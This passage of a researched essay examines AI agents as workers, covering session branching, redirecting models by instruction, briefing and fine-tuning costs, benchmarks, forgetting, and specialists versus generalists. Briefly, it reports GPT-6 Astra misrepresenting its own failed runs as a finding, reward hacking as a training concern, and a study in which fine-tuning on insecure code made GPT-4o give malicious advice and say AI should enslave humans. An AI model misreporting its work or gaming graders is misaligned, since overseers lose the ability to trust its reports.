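That procedure ends the original session. If the operator instead leaves the original running, there are two sessions with the same past. This is branching, and it copies an instance in the middle of a task. For example, an agent might spend an hour reading a large program to find a fault and come up with five possible repairs. The operator can then branch the session five ways and have each branch try a different repair, with everything the agent read still in its context. Five programmers would each have to read the program themselves or rely on a colleague's summary. The operator can also save the session's text and start from the same point next month, so one careful briefing can be reused for any number of instances.

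Branching copies only the text in the agent's context. If the agent has changed files, the operator has to copy those too, or the branches will overwrite each other's work. Some things can't be copied. If the agent promised to phone a customer at three o'clock and is then branched into five, each branch has the promise in its context, and the customer may get five calls.

### Does a copied expert keep its tacit knowledge?

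In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel claims that copied engineers keep their tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't easily put into words, such as a mechanic's ability to hear that a bearing is failing. Patel did not test this claim, and whether it holds depends on where the knowledge is stored.

If a skill is in the weights, the copy has it almost by definition, because the copy has the same weights. This holds even for skills that nobody understands or could describe, which is an advantage over people. A master mechanic who can judge bearings by ear can pass on that skill only by working alongside an apprentice for years. The main exception is that operators sometimes store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the numbers slightly and may weaken some skills.

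What an agent learns on the job is harder to preserve. Present models hold it in their context or in notes. Branching the session keeps all of it, but contexts have a maximum length (about a million tokens for Kimi K3), and an agent that works on something for a year will have to rely on notes and summaries. These tend to leave out tacit knowledge, so a new instance that starts from them may be in much the same position as a human engineer who inherits a predecessor's well-organized files.

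Patel expected firms to deal with this by training their AI on every system and codebase they rely on. This further training would put the knowledge into the weights, where copying preserves it, but merging what thousands of copies have learned is harder still. He also accepted that equal talent would not make firms equal. General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's, he wrote, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it.

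His idea of copying whole teams holds up better than one might expect. Among human colleagues, each person holds part of a working relationship in their head, so hiring one of them doesn't copy it. In a team of AI agents, both sides of the relationship are in contexts that the operator can save. Branching every member at once would keep the team's habits and shared history, including who checks whose work. The team's relationships with outsiders would not multiply, because a thousand copies of a successful sales team would all have the same contact at the same customer.

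## Redirecting a model by instruction

The easiest way to give a model a new job is to change its context and leave its weights alone. A law firm that uses a model to summarize contracts in the morning can have it check the firm's accounts in the afternoon by giving it the ledgers and a page of instructions.

### What goes into the context

A model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. If the context ends with a French lease and a request to translate it into Polish, the most probable next tokens are Polish. If it ends with a program and an error message, the model will most likely begin a fix. Developers also train models on many examples of instructions and good responses, so the weights store the ability to follow new instructions.

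Besides instructions, the user can add tools and documents, such as last year's accounts. A tool also enters the context as text, such as a description of how to look up a bank transfer by its number. When the model writes a request in the right format, the software around it does the lookup and adds the result to the context. An agent that handled refunds can start editing code once someone gives it different tools and permission to use them.

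Many agents can also load saved procedures, which are files that explain how to do a recurring job, such as closing a company's books at the end of the month. The context may hold only one line about each of several hundred procedures, and the software adds the full text of one when the agent needs it. This is close to Sotala's idea of minds that pass each other skills as modules, except that the file contains only what someone managed to write down, and the rest has to come from the weights. Instructions can't make a model write good Polish if its training data contained almost none, and they can't reliably get a model to help with a kind of job its developer trained it to refuse.

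### Two jobs on one server

For the machine, the switching cost is close to zero. A server can work on a legal query and a debugging task in the same batch. At each stage of the calculation, the chips multiply a table of weights, *W*, by a column of numbers for each session's current token. If *x*₁ belongs to the legal query and *x*₂ to the debugging task, then

*W*[*x*₁ *x*₂] = [*Wx*₁ *Wx*₂].

Both columns use the same *W*, and neither result affects the other. The server therefore doesn't have to unload or reset anything between law and programming, even if it works on both dozens of times a second.

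Many large models divide some of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. The mix of topics can therefore affect how evenly the chips share the work, but the operator still doesn't pay for a changeover.

Redirecting a model by instruction is most useful when demand is uneven. A firm with five lawyers and five programmers has to predict how much of each kind of work it will get, and if the legal work runs out, the lawyers can't clear a backlog of bugs. A firm that runs one model for both jobs only has to predict the total amount of work.

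### What a briefing costs

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 has been checking a landlord's leases, and its owner now wants it to find a bug in an 8,400-line program. Briefing it on the new task would cost about 80 cents, based on rough assumptions about the length of each item in the briefing.

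| Part of the briefing | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and a report of the error | 1,000 | $0.01 |
| Descriptions of the tools | 5,000 | $0.04 |
| Saved procedure for testing a repair | 4,000 | $0.03 |
| The program, at 10 or 11 tokens a line | 90,000 | $0.72 |
| Total | 100,000 | $0.80 |

A second instance with the same briefing would cost less if the provider still has the KV cache from the first. The provider charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, so the same 100,000 tokens would cost two cents.

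The owner also has to decide whether to keep the leases in the agent's context. If they take up 300,000 tokens, keeping them there costs about six cents for every step the agent takes, or $4.20 over 70 steps, which is several times the cost of the briefing. It is cheaper to save the morning's session and start a new one.

The work itself costs more than the briefing. The technology site VentureBeat put five kinds of bug into a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three attempts at each bug, with at most 70 tool uses per attempt. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts for about $89 in total, or roughly $6 per attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine for about $29, or roughly $2 per attempt.

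The owner's time may well cost more than either. Someone who earns $60 an hour and spends half an hour describing the error and finding the right files has added $30 to an 80-cent briefing. How long this takes depends on how much the model can work out for itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model fills in routine gaps from its context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. He was giving an opinion on a new product and had not run a controlled test. But if he is right, a more capable model can be harder to redirect, because its user has to write more careful instructions.

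### Correlation between benchmarks

An easy switch is of little use if the model is bad at the new job. Some evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers give to many models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* (January 2026) found that models that do well in one field tend to do well in others.

They sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and kept only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the rest. For every pair of benchmarks they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the same models. When there are no ties, it is

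ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in mathematics, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in coding. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that one order gives no help in predicting the other.

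The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, and 0.73 over all pairs. So models' ranks in mathematics predict their ranks in coding fairly well.

This doesn't show that any model is equally good at both. If five models score 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent in mathematics and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent in bookkeeping, the correlation is 1, but all five are too bad at bookkeeping to be used for it. An employer can use the correlation to choose between models, but needs the chosen model's actual score to judge whether it can do the job.

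The correlation may also be due in large part to when the models were released. Among schoolchildren between 5 and 16, reading and sprinting would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, though learning to read doesn't make anyone faster. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Different benchmarks might rank models released within a few months of each other less consistently. Some of the correlations are also based on very few models.

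A related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. A single sum, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, captured about half. The second captured much less and may be partly noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

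The analysis offers two explanations for the large shared component. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. "Claudiness" is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

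Which of the two explanations is right matters little to a user with an ordinary job in mind, because the model can do the job either way. It matters more for jobs that no developer has trained a model to do. If there is one underlying ability, a good model should do reasonably well at these too. If abilities are separate, instructions alone can redirect a model only to work that some developer has already trained it to do.

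Newer models are still uneven across fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it led Epoch's general index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and it scored a record 170 in mathematics. But it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering.

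A model's ability can vary even within a single job. In VentureBeat's test, all four models fixed the simplest bug in all three attempts, but none ever fixed the hardest, in which two separate errors hid each other. An owner who had tried only the simplest bug would have greatly overestimated all four models.

### Tests on real work

Benchmarks mostly consist of narrow tasks with clear answers. To see whether models can do an actual job, Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work and published results for six models on 17 November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index.

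Epoch had run a similar test in October with six models, including the predecessors of those two. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and designing research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

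In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged AI models' work by the criteria Epoch would use for an employee's. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they were 65 percent of the way to doing the job. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

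The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

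Scores on work like this are rising. In February 2026, agents failed all three tasks that researcher Anson Ho tried to give them in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* By October, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch had partly automated that step.

The test is harsh in that it holds a newcomer's first attempt to the standard for established staff, which many human recruits would also fail to meet. But a manager would explain to a recruit what was wrong with the chart and expect a better one the next week.

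The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance work, which covers a wider range of occupations. Its developers collected 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out less than a year earlier.

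Fable 5 is older than Fable 5.2, so the current rate may well be higher. The measure is also strict, because a project that is nine-tenths finished counts as a failure. Even so, a success rate of one in six is far below what the top models score on most benchmarks, and too low for a freelance designer to stay in business.

Some of the gap may exist because models have practised on public tests. OpenAI's GDPval is a public set of tasks from 44 occupations, and Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, has extended it with tasks of its own. All five models Mercor compared scored lower on the extended version, by 13 to 27 percentage points. Opus 5 fell from 85.6 percent to 62.9 percent, while Fable 5 fell from 78.6 percent to 65.3 percent and moved from last place to first. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone would not obviously change the ranking so much. Some models had probably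 become better at GDPval than at the occupations it represents.

A better model can also be harder to check. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. Fable 5, the best-performing model, fully solved just 3 percent of the 91 tasks. This makes redirecting a model risky even though the switch costs almost nothing. A lawyer who redirects a model from contracts to tax returns may be unable to tell whether the returns are right.

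### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who imagined firms full of copied engineers, also made one of the best-known objections to using current models as employees. In a June 2025 essay, he described spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these jobs passably but didn't improve. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

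He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. No notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist.

Patel accepted that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were poor, but they improved after he rewrote several paragraphs where the model could see the changes. The improvement disappeared when the session ended. An employer who redirects a human worker can expect the worker to keep improving at the new job for months, whereas a model would start each session at the same level.

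One reply is to keep the session going, but the context window limits how long it can last. Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens of context. Someone who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words in a working day gets through about 27,000 tokens, so a million tokens would hold less than eight weeks of work, even without any pictures. Anthropic charges the same rate per token however full the context is, but a long context takes up chip memory, which leaves room for fewer instances.

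Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. In a 2025 test called NoLiMa, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with that sentence. For example, the sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half their score on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent. This is probably partly because a model divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, so more irrelevant text can take attention away from the relevant sentence.

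Developers have since improved on this. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on a test of picking out the right one of eight similar passages from about a million tokens of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, had scored 18.5 percent. But finding a passage is easier than learning a job from a long record of corrections.

Another response to Patel is to use memory files, in which the agent writes down what it has learned. The software puts these notes into the context of later sessions. This works well for facts and rules, such as "this client wants prices without tax". It works less well when the agent has misunderstood its mistake, because every later session then starts with the same misunderstanding. In software engineering, much of what an agent needs to know is already in the code, but Patel expected written summaries to be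 unreliable in other fields.

Notes also accumulate until they no longer fit in the context. Operators can then use retrieval, in which software stores the notes elsewhere and adds only the relevant ones to the context. A common method turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current task, and picks the notes whose numbers are most similar. This can fail because a lesson may not resemble the situation in which it would help. A note that a client hates surprises could matter a great deal to an agent about to change the layout of an invoice, but a search for notes on invoices might not find it.

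To test whether models learn from practice, Epoch AI has them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. Each model plays eight practice games and then two scored games, and the better score counts. For most models, when the context reaches 250,000 tokens, the software replaces the older part with a summary, so these models must rely partly on summaries of earlier games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence, as of July 2026, that the models learned from experience.

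Epoch AI reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched top players. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the models learn across games, because a model that played equally well from its first game would get the same score. Testing for learning would require comparing each model's early games with its late ones.

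When notes work, they work better for AI than for people. If one instance discovers that a supplier writes the month before the day and saves this in a shared file, ten thousand other instances can have it in their contexts within seconds. An accounts clerk who learns this has to tell colleagues, some of whom will forget. But notes can't teach a skill like playing the saxophone, so for that the operator has to change the weights.

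## Retraining a model for new work, and what specialization costs

If instructions and notes are not enough, a developer can retarget a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its weights. Fine-tuning takes longer and costs far more than writing a briefing, and it can make the model worse at its old work.

### Learning from examples and from grades

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. An insurer that wants a model to settle water damage claims could collect 2,000 past claims and the decisions its best adjuster wrote for them. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make those decisions more probable, as it did with ordinary text in the model's original training.

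Reinforcement learning uses graded tasks instead of examples. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, or a second model with a list of criteria. The insurer would need a reliable way to recognize a good decision, but it would not need to write any itself.

Training on graded tasks only works if some attempts are better than others. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts. If a model always fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so a developer may have to train it on examples first.

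### Adapters

Changing every weight produces a second complete model. For Kimi K2.6 that would be another 500 GB file, which needs its own space in chip memory. Training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), because the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that specializes a model while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a table of weights *W* with

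*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product is as large as *W*, but the developer trains only the *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in *B* and *A* instead of the *d* × *k* numbers in *W*. With *d* = *k* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, that means

16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144

numbers instead of 67.1 million, or one 256th as many. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. If *r* is 1, every row of *BA* is a multiple of the same row.

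Adapters save less compute than this suggests. Training one takes about 67 percent of the compute needed for full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. The software still runs the whole model forwards to get an answer and backwards to trace the errors. It only skips calculating a change to each original weight.

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The adapters learned equally well on small and medium-sized datasets. They fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could store, and sometimes when each training step used very many examples. Attaching adapters only to the attention layers also gave worse results.

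In reinforcement learning, adapters matched full training even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this, because a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information however long the answer is. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the grades. A rank-1 adapter for that 8-billion-weight model contains 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that information. In supervised fine-tuning, the model can learn from every token of an example, so large sets of examples can fill an adapter.

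One server can hold many adapters over a single copy of the original weights. If two sessions in the same batch use different adapters, the chips need to compute

*W*₁′*x*₁ = *Wx*₁ + *B*₁(*A*₁*x*₁) and *W*₂′*x*₂ = *Wx*₂ + *B*₂(*A*₂*x*₂).

They can multiply *W* by both columns at once, as they would without adapters, and then add a small correction to each result. S-LoRA, a system Ying Sheng and colleagues built for this in 2023, keeps the adapters in the server's main memory and copies only those in use to the chips, so a single chip can serve thousands of adapters.

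A rank-16 adapter for the same model would have about 44 million numbers, by Thinking Machines Lab's figures. At 16 bits each, they would take up 88 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. A 400-gigabit link could carry the adapter in about two thousandths of a second. The insurer's specialist and a law firm's specialist can therefore share chips, and the operator can switch between them from one request to the next.

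### A budget for retraining

Suppose the insurer decides to train its model by reinforcement learning. The model needs a place to practise, which developers call an environment, so the insurer orders a working replica of its claims software. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that replicas of websites often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of a complex program such as Slack costs around $300,000. Each task in the environment also needs instructions and a grader. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few very complex ones in software engineering cost $20,000.

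Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute for each task. They expected a model to write 500,000 tokens per attempt and to make 64 attempts, at $15 per million tokens:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480.

Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, and they were arguing that customers should buy expensive ones. The $15 was xAI's price for its Grok 4 model in August 2025. At $40 per million tokens, the price of the top models in November 2026, the result would be $1,280. Both prices presumably include a profit margin, so a developer that trains its own model would pay less.

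The insurer also needs people who know the work. Experts who work through Mercor earn more than $85 an hour on average, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Together, these figures give a rough budget for a 500-task project.

| Item | Assumption | First model | Next base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of the claims software | High quality | $300,000 | – |
| 500 graded tasks | $1,000 each | $500,000 | – |
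| 600 expert examples | $100 each | $60,000 | – |
| Compute for one training run | $480 per task | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Expert check of 200 decisions | Half an hour each at $85 an hour | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Total | | $1,108,500 | $248,500 |

Compute makes up 22 percent of the first total. But if the insurer needs five training runs to get a usable model, compute costs $1.2 million, more than all the other items combined.

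The last column shows what the insurer pays when a better base model comes out. An adapter contains corrections to one set of weights, so the insurer has to train and test again. This may happen often. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and its successor was on sale by November. The insurer can reuse the replica and the examples with the new model, and can reuse the tasks until they become too easy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

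If 1,000 instances handle claims, the first project costs about $1,100 per instance. If the insurer needs only three, the project costs about $370,000 per instance, and hiring three people may be cheaper. Fine-tuning therefore suits common jobs much better than rare ones.

Some real projects have spent an even smaller share of their money on compute. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 expert examples cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, a larger Chinese model, they estimate $500,000 for compute and $14 million for data. The data figure assumes that people labelled all of the roughly 140,000 training samples at $100 each, and the company may have found a cheaper way.

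Zhu and Kang also estimate that, across the industry, data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, but they counted only the compute for the final training runs of released models, not the earlier experiments. Barber and Denain reach almost the opposite conclusion about the largest developers. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's research compute for 2026 at around $19 billion. Both accounts could be right, because a developer looking for new methods spends mostly on compute, while a firm applying a known method to one job may spend mostly on people.

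### Jobs without checkable answers

The insurer's budget assumes that software can grade the model's decisions. Automatic grading is easiest in mathematics, where a problem needs only a known answer. In programming, tests can show that code works but not that it is well designed. In many other fields, someone has to write criteria for each task, and a model may learn to meet the criteria without doing the job, which developers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as a main concern, and one said that getting a grader right takes many rounds of checking.

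If no software can grade the work, experts have to. If an expert paid $85 an hour spends half an hour grading each attempt, a single training run with 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $1.36 million to grade, more than the insurer's whole budget. A developer can train on fewer attempts, or have another model grade them, though somebody then has to check its grading. In therapy or diplomacy, even an expert might not know for months whether an attempt succeeded.

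A human adjuster would also learn the job from far fewer than 32,000 attempts. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rejects the objection that this comparison is unfair to models because evolution did most of people's training in advance. He argues that the human genome has no room for an equivalent of trained weights, since it holds 3 GB, only 1 to 2 percent of which codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning, but that each person still has to do the learning in one lifetime.

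### What the model forgets

A model uses many of the same weights for different skills, so training it for one job can damage its ability to do others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, a surgeon who takes up accountancy may get rusty at surgery but does not lose the skill within a week.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or programming, and three were models that Tang and colleagues had trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal. Fine-tuning made the models much better at their intended jobs. Average accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.3 to 56.0 percent. But scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and answering questions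 about a text, fell by an average of 33.2 points. A nutrition model would estimate the carbohydrates in the input "Hello, world!", and one of the three recognized only 10.7 percent of requests that weren't about food, down from 99.6 percent before fine-tuning.

The nutrition models account for much of that average fall. For the mathematics and programming models alone, the average fall is about 24 points. Several tests also require answers in a particular format, so the models may have kept some knowledge that they no longer presented correctly.

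Earlier experiments had found that adapters reduce forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained models for programming and mathematics on about 100,000 questions with answers or about 20 billion tokens of text. With adapters of the usual size, the models learned less of the new subject than with full fine-tuning but kept more of their other abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's results suggest that models with adapters learn less mainly when the training set is large.

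How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning on examples and some by reinforcement learning, and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained on examples lost a substantial part of theirs.

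Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's answers from its original ones. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before training and *q*(*y*) is its probability afterwards. Suppose that two wordings of an answer are equally correct, and that the original model uses one 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. If training changes this to 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.04. If training reverses the preference, to 10 and 90, the divergence is 1.36, although the answers are no more correct. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own answers, so it tends to keep a wording that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, it has to adopt the wording of whoever wrote the examples.

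The divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71 percent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then made examples for the digit task that were all correct and as close as possible to the original model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A firm might therefore reduce forgetting by having the original model draft the examples and training it only on the correct ones.

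*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) qualifies this with tests on a model of the same size that learned to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal structure, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The divergence also did not fully predict how much the model forgot.

Another remedy is to mix old training material with the new. Jupiter-N's developers could do this because their base model, Nemotron 3 Super, has public training data, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). They also had the original model generate some material like the old data, a method that is useful for anyone without access to that data.

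Tang and colleagues avoid further training. The specialist model answers first, and the general model then writes the final answer with the specialist's answer in its context. This kept 92 percent of what fine-tuning had gained and recovered 94 percent of what it had lost, but the owner has to run two models for every request.

Copying makes forgetting much less serious for a model than for a person. If training ruins a model's French, the owner can go back to the old weights, or use the old model for French and the new one for claims. The damage is harder to avoid when one request needs both abilities. Tang and colleagues' nutrition models were fine-tuned on English descriptions of meals. When someone described a meal in another language, the models answered in that language 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent before fine-tuning.

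The owner also has to notice what the model has forgotten. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. An insurer that tests its model only on claims would probably miss even more.

### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in conversations unrelated to the new job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice on other subjects or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to a selected set of questions about 20 percent of the time, whereas the original model never did.

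The apparent purpose of the code seems to have mattered. In a control experiment, the users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The model learned from the same kind of code, but its other behaviour stayed normal.

Betley and colleagues chose questions likely to bring out the problem, so it would appear less often in ordinary use. But a test of the model's coding would not have shown that it had become hostile. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore repeat its general safety tests, even if the new job looks harmless. The $8,500 the insurer budgeted for evaluation covers only the claims work, so adding the safety tests would raise the cost.

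### Specialists against generalists

Retraining is only worth the money if the specialized model does better than a general model with a good briefing. In March 2023, the financial company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained largely on financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. When Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two later that year, GPT-4 was better at judging the tone of financial news and at answering questions about company accounts, although OpenAI had not built it for finance.

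Specialists do better when the task is narrow. Zhu and Kang report that SkyRL-SQL, trained with $360 of compute, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini at writing database queries. In Tang and colleagues' nutrition test, three small models had an average error of 35.3 before fine-tuning and 16.4 afterwards. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a strong general model, had an error of 17.4. The lowest error, 14.1, came from giving Gemini the answers of a specialist with 4 billion weights. So the specialist had learned something that the general model lacked, and the general model could correct some of the specialist's mistakes.

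Small specialists are also cheaper to run. A model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 GB at 16 bits per weight and needs little compute per token, so a firm that estimates the nutrients in a million meals a day might choose it even if a general model were equally accurate. But the specialist is of little use for anything else. A general model with the specialist's answers in its context, or with an adapter that the operator can remove, remains more fungible between tasks.

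### Whether training for one job helps with another

Developers can pay for fewer training environments if reinforcement learning on one job also makes a model better at others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with agents in five simulated settings: an online shop, questions that require a search engine, household chores, crafting in a game, and moving around a grid. They trained a model with 7 billion weights in one setting at a time and tested it in all five. On average, it gained about 41 points in the setting where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others.

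The gains were larger between similar settings. Training on search questions raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, since the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the entire instruction into the search box. But training in the grid reduced the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid setting lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent had apparently come to rely on that list. Leading developers train much larger models on far more varied tasks, and that training may transfer better, but these results give little reason to expect that training a model well for one job will make it good at others.

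Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems capable of doing AI research would produce a system that is mostly good at AI research and at tests. Some people expect them instead to soon produce one that is better than people at everything. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed argues that models become good at what they practise. Programmers have left a huge record of their work on the internet, so models can practise programming. For most jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning does not help if the relevant data does not exist. He also thinks AI researchers in a data centre could not simulate the data, because they could not check the simulation against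 the real job. Some of the information does not exist until real customers choose what to buy. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which will be slow and expensive.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the best reply: learning methods transfer even though trained models do not. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can train a network to master either game. Engineers developed the design behind today's language models for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. People likewise do string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savanna. Instead of simulating every job, AI researchers could therefore develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, and then collect examples of each job. If 1,000 people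 in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience.

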